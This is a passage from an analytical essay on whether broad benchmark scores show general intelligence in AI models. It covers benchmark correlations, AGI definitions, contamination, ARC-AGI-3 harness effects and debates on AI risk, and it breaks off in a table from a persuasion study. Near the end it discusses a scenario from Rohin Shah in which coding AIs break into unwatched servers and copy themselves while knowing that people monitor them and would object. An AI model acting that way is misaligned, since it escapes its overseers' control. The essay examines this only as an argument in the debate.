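Krakauer also infers from negative correlations that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the arithmetic would produce such correlations for almost any set of models. After he removed the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the factor amounts to subtracting each model's average standardised score from its five results. The remainders must then add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. Under these conditions the average correlation is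 about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, even if no trade-off exists.

The correlations after removing only the time trend are more informative, and all ten were positive. The strongest was between school arithmetic and simple programming (0.90), followed by competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.86). School arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at only 0.47. Krakauer sees two groups, tests of routine execution and tests of reasoning. But the arithmetic and programming tests are also much easier than the competition mathematics and science tests, so difficulty might explain the grouping just as well.

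Krakauer reports 28 correlations among six benchmarks in one sentence and among eight in another. The figure fits eight benchmarks, since six have only 15 pairs. He also compares an average correlation of 0.71 for five benchmarks, after removing the time trend, with a raw average of 0.82 for the set of eight. These inconsistencies don't change the main finding of a strong general factor.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

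Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve individually. These abilities rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all.

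For example, three companies might each train a model on forty unrelated skills. The second company spends twice as much as the first on every skill, and the third spends three times as much. Their models score 50%, 60% and 70% on every benchmark. The benchmarks correlate perfectly even though the skills are unrelated, and the one factor that explains all the variance measures only the companies' budgets.

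If the three models then took a test of a forty-first skill that no company had paid for, they might all score 20% in the contingent world. In the deep world, the third model should score highest and the first lowest, because the ability behind the other forty scores should help here too.

Epoch's main evidence for the contingent world is the second component in its data. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as computer use and office work, and relatively weak at interpreting video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other work in which a model acts over many steps, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this weak evidence, partly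 because the component was only borderline statistically significant. It gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if general ability carried over easily.

Tuning also appears to let developers raise one score a lot without raising the rest. In Hardy and colleagues' data, a label that usually marks instruction-tuned models was associated with an increase of 1.82 in the ability specific to following instructions and a decrease of 0.22 in general ability. It was also associated with a decrease of 1.03 in the ability specific to a test of reasoning about stories, though that difference was much less consistent.

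But the effect of model size is hard to explain if benchmark scores correlate only because developers work on many skills at once. A developer often trains a small and a large model on much the same data, with no separate work on chemistry or law for the large one, yet the large one usually does better at both. Size could still help by letting the network store more unrelated skills, much like a larger pool of processes in Thomson's theory. This extra capacity would be a common cause of high scores, but it wouldn't help with a skill missing from the training data.

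To separate the two readings, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual, because the training data is secret. And a new test attracts attention when the best models do badly on it, so the famous examples are a biased sample.

Researchers could reduce the second problem by writing several dozen odd tests in advance and promising to publish every result. They should also compare models of similar size and age. The new tests should rank the models much as the old ones do if the deep reading is right, and the two rankings should be nearly unrelated if the contingent reading is right. A result in between would show how much of the general factor reaches beyond what developers trained for. A developer could run a stricter version, a transfer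 experiment with better-chosen targets, by improving one skill in one of two copies of a model and then giving both copies the odd tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues have come closest so far, by giving ten models three tests from neuropsychology. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing part of a pattern. It is a standard measure in psychology of fluid reasoning, which correlates very strongly with *g* in people. The models' scores on the picture version were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.09) to their average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

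That result seems to support the contingent reading, but with ten models at most, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The models also had trouble with images in general, so the test may have measured their ability to process images. The combined score on all three neuropsychological tests correlated with ordinary benchmarks at 0.86, which favours the deep reading. These tests are also well known, so they don't meet Epoch's condition that tests be absent from the models' training data.

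The truth probably lies somewhere between the two worlds, and where it lies matters a great deal for step 2. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board even in the contingent world, as long as developers can keep paying for data and computing power. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately, and high scores on forty tasks would be weak evidence of ability on a forty-first that nobody had thought to pay for.

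## Whether broad benchmark success shows general intelligence

Step 3 of the four-step argument takes as its premise that a model's forty scores come from one capacity, and adds that this capacity is of the same kind as general intelligence in humans or animals. Several well-known papers make this claim, or come close to it, based on test results. They use "general intelligence" in different senses, and the results support some of their claims better than others.

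### Sparks, levels and a score out of 100

In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. According to Krakauer, the paper made explicit the claim that large language models have a form of general intelligence, and based it on GPT-4's success at novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4 might have seen standard benchmarks in training, so the team avoided relying on them and made up its own tests. In one, GPT-4 had to say how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they wouldn't fall over. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and putting the laptop on top.

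The argument in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" assumes that a model needs general ability to meet a request nobody has made before. That is more plausible for the egg-stacking task than for an exam question. But Bubeck and his colleagues judged for themselves which tasks were new and which answers were good, and outsiders had no access to that version of GPT-4. They acknowledged that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal.

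Later that year, Morris and colleagues published *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. It grades a system's performance and its generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold." According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a system reaches Level 2 if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, Level 3 at the 90th percentile, Level 4 at the 99th, and Level 5 if it outperforms everyone. Systems from around 2024 reached only Level 1, "Emerging AGI".

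Morris and colleagues didn't supply a fixed set of tests, so a system's level depends on which tasks the grader picks and how many count as "most". According to *Defining AI Agents*, they also hold that only a system's capabilities matter, not the processes behind them. A system could therefore reach Level 5 without working anything like a human mind. Their scale combines breadth with skill, but a high level wouldn't establish step 3 without evidence about the kind of capacity involved.

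In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare models with people more directly. They count an AI as AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult. "Versatility" here means the breadth of a person's skills, not the ability to master new fields. They took ten broad abilities from a modern version of Carroll's hierarchy, adapted psychologists' tests for people, and made each ability worth 10 points. A total score of 100 would count as AGI.

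| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. A model with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, although it couldn't learn a colleague's name and remember it the next day. Weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that such choices need to be disclosed, even though the underlying theory of human abilities is much older than the debate about AGI. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so we can infer little about current models from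 its scores.

A less obvious problem with the list is that psychologists built the hierarchy behind it from differences between people, so, like *g*, it leaves out any ability that everyone has to the same degree. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding very easy questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. But the hierarchy could leave out the very abilities that all humans have and all chimpanzees lack.

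### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the boldest version of step 3 in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, which they answered yes. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can still recognise clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their argument.

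Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the lower two.

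The strongest argument that broad benchmark success shows general intelligence is that models should be judged by the same standard as people. We can't observe other people's thoughts directly, so we infer their intelligence from what they do. Ten minutes of conversation is usually enough, and we don't require exams in forty subjects first. If a stranger who wrote to us could prove theorems, fix our software and explain a contract, we wouldn't doubt that the stranger was generally intelligent. By this standard, anyone who doubts that a model with the same abilities is generally intelligent should say what else is required and check that people have it.

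Chen and colleagues then apply this test to several proposed requirements for intelligence. They argue that models' confident false statements don't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories too. Lacking a body doesn't rule it out either, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent. Nor do models need to set their own goals, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never did anything unprompted.

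Chen and colleagues' comment uses its terms loosely. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes it for shifting from general intelligence to AGI. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues also define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an anthropocentric bias to include tasks that need a body. They could fix this inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks that people can do through text and images, but that would support a narrower claim than their conclusion that humans are no longer alone in having general intelligence.

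Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more basic objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expanded version of their letter to *Nature*. They argue that benchmark scores, even on many tasks, aren't sufficient evidence of general intelligence. (Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks's definition.) The case for that position depends on how a system could score well without having the ability being tested.

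### A museum of everything

Raji and colleagues named their paper after a 1974 *Sesame Street* book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has one room for carrots, another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had 20 times as many categories as the most popular collections before it, and one of its creators later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE, a set of language tests, was presented as a general evaluation of language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that neither of these influential benchmarks can represent general ability at seeing or reading, because each is a finite collection of particular items.

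No exam for people covers every task either, and a finite sample of tasks could in principle measure general ability, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the views of millions. But the poll works because the pollster picks voters at random from a known list. No such list exists for cognitive tasks, and Raji and colleagues make the stronger point that researchers tend to choose whatever tasks are easy to collect. They cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers competed to classify irises and mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

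Choosing benchmarks for convenience probably makes models look broader than they are. Tasks with easily checked answers are convenient benchmarks, but they also suit reinforcement learning best. A set of forty benchmarks may therefore contain many of the tasks that developers can most easily train a model to do, and few like calming an angry customer or noticing that a project has the wrong goal.

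Raji and colleagues still see a role for benchmarks, but they say researchers should choose tasks systematically or with the help of a theory of the abilities in question. Hendrycks and colleagues have since tried to do so. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a newer framework, says existing efforts still don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, and it proposes its own list of the abilities that an AGI should match. A good list would answer much of Raji and colleagues' objection, though the tests for each ability would still need to be valid.

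### Questions the model has seen before

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on some of its questions. Suppose 40 of a test's 100 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right and half of the others. It scores 70%, although it can solve only 50% of new questions. If every benchmark in a set of forty were contaminated in this way, all forty scores would be too high, and the model would look skilled at a wide range of tasks.

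Kearns reviews evidence that models' scores can shift when problems are paraphrased, as they did in Navarro Carranza's experiment, or when only the names in an arithmetic problem are changed. A child who understands a problem about Anna's apples can also solve it when the apples are Omar's. The models may have memorised the wording, or they may be sensitive to irrelevant details, but neither explanation suggests a firm grasp of arithmetic.

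Testers can avoid contamination by writing new questions, which can't already be in a model's training data. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and in July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal.

Near copies are harder to rule out. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, developers increasingly train models on benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. This isn't necessarily cheating, because students also practise on past papers. Practising on 10,000 similar problems doesn't matter if we want to know whether a model can do undergraduate calculus, but it makes the test almost useless if we want to know whether the model can master a field for which nobody prepared it. Step 3 is a claim of the second kind, at least when general intelligence means versatility,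 so a test can be valid for customers' purposes and still be invalid for step 3.

### When a test for people measures something else

Repeating a string of digits tests people's working memory because they can't look back at the digits. A language model's input normally remains available while it produces an answer, so the task is closer to copying from a page. Hendrycks and colleagues include digit recall in their working-memory tests, along with harder exercises that require updating a list. A perfect score on the recall test wouldn't be the same evidence of working memory in a model as it is in a person.

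Quattrociocchi and colleagues give other examples. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and the pigeons succeeded even with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that pigeons could think about people as we do. In a recent medical study, models remained accurate even when key inputs were missing. If a model gives the right diagnosis without the patient's scan, a correct answer to that question doesn't show that the model can read scans.

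In one experiment, people and models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident answer.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour is no evidence about whether the underlying processes support general intelligence. Their own examples don't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers found that the underlying processes differed because the models and the people behaved differently when the evidence was mixed. The medical study exposed a flaw by removing information and observing what the models did. Both examples are reasons to develop better behavioural tests.

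*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) goes further and claims to show that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible. Its main evidence seems to result from a scoring fault. On knowledge questions, every model that produced usable answers scored 100% under a rule that required an exact match, but only 25% to 62% from a grader meant to be more lenient.

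Defenders of step 3 could say that the process doesn't matter, since an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. This is a good reply to someone who denies that models are useful, but it's a weaker defence of step 3. An aeroplane that has flown only from paved runways can fly, but we shouldn't expect it to land on a branch just because birds can. Similarly, we want to know whether a model's capacity is like ours in the respects that would let it succeed on tasks we haven't tested.

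### Skill, or the power to learn?

Language models learn from far more text than any person. Amii's *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* puts the amount at more than a trillion words, about 1,000 times what a typical 13-year-old has experienced. A model's high scores may therefore reflect how much text it was trained on rather than how well it would learn something new.

Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage quoted on Daily Nous, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a year. That is true of their chess. But if both had to learn Go next, most of us would bet on the one who had learned chess faster. General intelligence, in the sense of versatility, includes the ability to learn new tasks, so the speed of learning is relevant to it.

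*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives a better reply to the objection that models need far more data than people do. It compares evolution to pre-training: children don't start from nothing, because billions of years of evolution have given them useful biases. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a similar point about driving. People seem to learn to drive in about thirty hours, but they are adapting what they learned over many earlier years.

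However, evolution can't have given us anything like a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold two bits each, or roughly 0.75 gigabytes in total, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome could contain a very good method for learning, but then people would be better learners than the models, as the objection claims.

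Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, using puzzles that are new to the test-taker. Each puzzle in his original set, from 2019, has a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every area enclosed by a red outline might turn yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes one such puzzle as quite doable for people and quite challenging for AIs.

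Language models did poorly on Chollet's puzzles for years. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved about 5%. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained that version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so its training covered the format but not the test items. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Leading models initially solved less than 5% of it, and within a year the best solved more than half.

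ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation behind the tests set the human standard by trying the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

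A model plays the ARC-AGI-3 games through a harness, the software that sends it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that its models scored much higher when the harness preserved their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories to fit the context window. ARC Prize now offers both features in its Provider Adapter harness.

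In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a gap of 37 points on the same games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which its own coverage had made, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the Standard harness, so the fair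 comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

The gap suggests that most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness were failures to keep track of what it had already worked out. If a person forgot everything except their own notes after each move, they might also do badly at an unfamiliar game, and we wouldn't conclude that they were slow to understand games. So the Standard score partly measures note-taking. ARC Prize has reasons for keeping it all the same. It allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. (Nobody has explained why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with low effort than with none.)

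A low score on a new test can therefore mislead as easily as a high one. Treating GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% as a measure of how well it could learn new rules is the same kind of mistake as treating an exam score as a measure of versatility.

Astra also learned the games from little experience. In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had written that current systems did not generalise reliably to new situations. Astra's results are evidence against that claim for the best models, at least in small games.

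However, counting actions doesn't account for Astra's training or the human players' decades of life before the first move. A company could also have a model practise on thousands of similar games, which would make the genre familiar even though the secret test games were new. ARC Prize says that its games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, so they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

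The ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence of versatility than any number of exam passes, because the player has to discover the rules during the test. But the benchmark covers only one family of short tasks. Learning a new job also requires remembering what one learned last month, and the Provider Adapter's record of a single game doesn't test that.

### Do machines deserve a higher bar?

Chen and colleagues could still say that critics demand more of models than they would of people. If a person learned each of these games faster than average, nobody would object that the games had fixed rules. Holding machines to a higher standard requires a reason, and the replies to their comment give several.

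In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't fully understand how minds produce it. Vannacci holds that language models don't need this explanation because we know how they work. People designed them to predict the next piece of text, and this explains their behaviour. To establish AGI, Vannacci would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

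No machine that we fully understood could meet this requirement. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how the brain produces behaviour, people would fail it too. Explaining behaviour by its mechanism is compatible with explaining it by intelligence, just as a calculator still does arithmetic when we understand all its circuits. Knowing that developers trained a network to predict text also doesn't tell us how it makes those predictions. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) make the related argument that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to give further justification.

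Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in many environments, and that people who claim it has arrived have weakened the term. They are right that Legg and Hutter didn't have passing a fixed set of tests in mind. But Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on how much reward an agent collects, whatever mechanism it uses. The history therefore supports asking for more varied and less familiar tests, but it doesn't support the demand for a particular mechanism.

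The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a better reason in a comment on Daily Nous. He starts with an old counterexample, an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible message. It would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Such a table can't exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ messages of just 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that the table is impracticable but says his point is conceptual, that intelligence isn't the same thing as good output. Chen and colleagues can agree with that and still treat good output as evidence of intelligence.

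But Maudlin also says that this evidence should be weighed together with everything else we know. In a grocery store, we can tell at a glance that something is a real apple. If we learned that many people were trying hard to make convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. When a person passes an exam, we know that they have a human brain and haven't read most of the internet, which we can't say of a model.

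Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that a person really understands chemistry. They would have a 90% chance of passing an exam with that understanding and a 10% chance without it. If they pass, the probability that they understand chemistry rises to 90%. A model with the same initial probability might also have a 90% chance of passing with understanding, but a 60% chance without it, because it has trained on so many similar questions. If the model passes, the probability rises only to 60%. Passing is weaker evidence in the model's case because the model is more likely to pass without understanding, not because of prejudice.

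This justifies a stricter standard only for familiar tests. A model without the ability would be no more likely than a person without it to solve a problem unlike anything in the training data, so its success on such a problem should be equally strong evidence of the ability. The disagreement is then a practical one about which tests are really new. Chen and colleagues are right that critics can't keep rejecting behavioural evidence on principle, though, as their critics say, exam results were never the best evidence to offer.

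Even when a test is new, success on it supports a narrower conclusion about an AI model than about a person. If someone learns an unfamiliar board game in an afternoon, we can be fairly confident that they could also learn to work in a shop, because we have met many people and know which abilities usually go together. We have much less experience of this kind with AI models. The correlations between their benchmark scores don't make up for this, because most of those benchmarks test things that developers were already trying to improve. To show that it is versatile, a model would therefore have to succeed at many new tasks that have little in common, not just one family of new games.

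## How arguments about AI risk use the comparison with human intelligence

According to step 4 of the four-step argument, we can expect general intelligence to do for an AI what it did for humans. Writers on AI risk often mean that general intelligence made humans powerful enough to decide the fate of chimpanzees, and that a machine with more of it could decide ours.

People draw three conclusions from the comparison with human intelligence. The most modest is that a versatile machine is possible, because humans are versatile. Another is that an AI that gets better in one field will get better in all of them. Some writers also conclude that versatility will arrive suddenly, once AI passes a threshold. Several people in the debate accept the first conclusion and reject the other two.

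### Humans as an existence proof

The modest argument has three premises:

1. Humans can master fields for which evolution never prepared them.
2. They do it with brains, which are physical systems that process information.
3. A machine can process information in any way that a brain can.

It follows that a machine could master such fields too. Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 1 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* by pointing out that our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear.

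Some of the people who worry least about AI taking over accept this argument. In a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi for the podcast *The Inside View*, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, said he feared people misusing AI far more than AI acting by itself. But he called humans "a proof of concept" for their level of generality, and thought something even more general might be possible.

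The argument doesn't establish when or how anyone will build such a machine. People could see from birds that heavy things can fly thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. To predict that versatile machines will exist, we need another premise, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers one in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022). He notes that many scientists are working out how the brain learns, and doubts that anyone could stop all of them, everywhere and forever, from solving the problem and writing the program.

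Byrnes also expects these machines to far surpass us. He estimates that computer chips are 10 million times as fast as the brain, so a machine could think 100 times as fast as a person even if programmers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel. It could also copy itself and give each copy a different part of a project. These claims may be right, but the existence of humans doesn't prove them, because no human can think that fast or copy themselves. The claims depend on facts about computers, such as how much of a chip's speed a thinking program could use.

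### Would a better programmer be better at everything?

The best-known argument for very fast progress starts with an AI that is good at AI research:

1. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to design a better AI.
2. The new AI is also better at AI research, so it designs a better one still, and so on.
3. Whatever makes each AI better at AI research also makes it better at everything else, including strategy and persuasion.

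The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes the expected end point of such an explosion as a "superintelligence", a system that far surpasses human cognitive abilities.

The comparison with humans supports premise 3. Whatever changed between apes and people made us better at sailing, metalwork and algebra, so a similar change in an AI might improve all its abilities.

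An earlier version of the argument didn't need premise 3. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design an even better one. Good's definition included generality, but anyone who starts with an AI that is good only at programming has to explain how it becomes general.

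Richards rejected premise 3. He accepted that an AI very good at writing code might write other AIs, and that some of those might be good at other things. But if it wrote an AI that was even better at code, he saw no reason to expect the new one to be better at anything else. He also doubted that such an AI would escape human control, because it would have to know how to manipulate people, and he didn't think an excellent programmer would be particularly good at that. Somebody would have to build an AI that specialised in manipulation.

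Richards cited the no-free-lunch theorem but acknowledged that it covers all possible tasks, not just the ones we care about. He relied more on experience with trained networks, which transfer well to related tasks but, in his view, had never convincingly transferred to arbitrary ones. He thought DeepMind's Gato showed that training within one domain works better, although Gato's results were mixed.

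Richards concluded that no single system would ever predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about a family visit.

### Byrnes: a general system can fetch the tool it lacks

Byrnes replied that Richards had the wrong kind of system in mind. In Byrnes's view, the "general" in AGI should mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "universal", as in a general proof of a theorem. A system that is general in this sense doesn't need an innate skill at folding proteins. If it doesn't know how to fold one, it downloads AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it reads the textbooks and tries to invent it.

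To make this plausible, Byrnes imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers, money to hire people, and 30 years. Von Neumann might be able to build a first-rate system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and he might also be able to build a first-rate robot for directing traffic. Working out what kind of system would do the job, and then building it, takes much the same skill in both cases, even though folding proteins and directing traffic have nothing in common.

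Byrnes's argument therefore depends on versatility, meaning that skill at solving one unfamiliar problem carries over to the next. It doesn't require programming skill to transfer to manipulation. Von Neumann's example shows that a mind can be versatile, but it isn't evidence that an AI with high programming scores is.

An AI that lacks a tool also needs time and materials to build it. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and even a brilliant designer could not have trained it without those data. An AI that had to build its own tools would be slow at some jobs, and people might notice what it was building.

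Richards raised the possibility of many specialised AIs that call on one another, much as a society calls on its artists and scientists, and wondered how far such a system would count as an AGI. Byrnes thinks it would count fully. In his view, the term should bring to mind exactly this kind of system, one that can call on other AIs and build more when the existing ones aren't enough.

In the comments below his reply, Byrnes also criticised an argument that errs in the opposite direction: GPT-3 is fairly general, so it is an AGI, and GPT-3 isn't dangerous, so AGI isn't dangerous. The argument depends on using one word for both breadth and versatility, the same mistake the executive made at the product launch in the first section.

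One reader suggested that a bigger GPT with more training in using tools might just qualify as general. Byrnes was sceptical, and expected future language models to be moderately useful, like computers and video calls, unless programmers turned them into something more like agents. Developers have since trained language models to run programs, search the web and operate other software, so current systems can use existing tools, which is the easier half of what Byrnes described.

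### Shah: the risk doesn't depend on it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, responded to published extracts from the interview. He agreed with most of what Richards had said, including that making an AI better at coding wouldn't necessarily make it better at anything else, but he didn't see why that should make anyone less worried about AI.

In Shah's view, the argument for runaway progress needs only one feedback loop. More ideas lead to more output, more output supports more "people" (here, copies of the AI), and more people have more ideas.

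Suppose a company uses AIs to do AI research, and they need 12 months to find improvements that double the number of copies it can run. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, twice as many copies will finish it in 6 months, and the one after that will take 3. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings will take 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last. It can speed up even if the AIs never improve at anything except AI research.

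Shah also thought that this loop mattered little to the case for risk, as long as AI systems somehow become much more capable than humanity. He found it very plausible that the first AIs to excel at coding would be bad at manipulating people. But they could break into servers that nobody was watching closely and run copies of themselves there, where the copies could learn and plan. To do this, an AI would have to know that people were monitoring it and would object to its plans, which takes much less understanding of people than manipulating them does.

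This reply is harder for Richards to answer than Byrnes's because it grants Richards's main claim. But it doesn't remove the need for versatility. If the copies have to learn new skills on those servers, they have to be good at learning things outside programming. The hacking itself doesn't require that ability, so a specialist could carry out the early part of Shah's scenario.

### Many gadgets, or many services

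The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks general intelligence is a meaningless concept, except as a name for *g*. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes a letter in which he calls most descriptions of AGI circular or mystical. Pinker would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball play is clever, for example, depends on whether you are trying to win and on the league's rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so we should expect "just better and better gadgets" rather than an algorithm that can do everything.

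Nintil replies that Pinker's own definition gives generality a meaning. A system is more general if it can attain more of the goals we might give it, and by that standard people are more general than monkeys. Pinker's conclusion also doesn't follow from his definition. For example, the best route depends on the destination, but a navigation program uses one method to find routes to millions of destinations. Intelligence may or may not work this way, and a definition can't settle whether it does. Pinker is right that no system could attain every goal, but few arguments about AI risk require one that can.

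K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future in which a large collection of AI services makes it unnecessary to build a single general system. Each service does a limited job, such as translating, designing circuits or checking the designs, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can come to cover any task that people want done, including AI research. AI could then speed up its own development without any single system improving itself or pursuing its own long-term goals.

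Byrnes would presumably call the whole collection an AGI, so he and Drexler barely disagree about what the technology could do. The important difference is whether some part of the collection decides what the rest should work on. A drug company could have its staff choose every step of a project and send each one to a different service. But the company might save a lot of time by handing the whole project to one AI that uses the other services. This commercial pressure is a good reason to doubt that companies will stick to limited services.

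Developers also haven't built separate specialist models for most language tasks. Drexler's proposal may have been a poor guide to how companies would build AI, but it remains useful as advice about how to use it, because a model that answers a single request and then stops provides a limited service.

### Programmers that can also persuade

Richards doubted that an AI could be excellent at programming and also particularly good at influencing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

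In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was. Afterwards they rated the statement again. For comparison, some participants chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points further the persuaders moved people than this neutral chat did.

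| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
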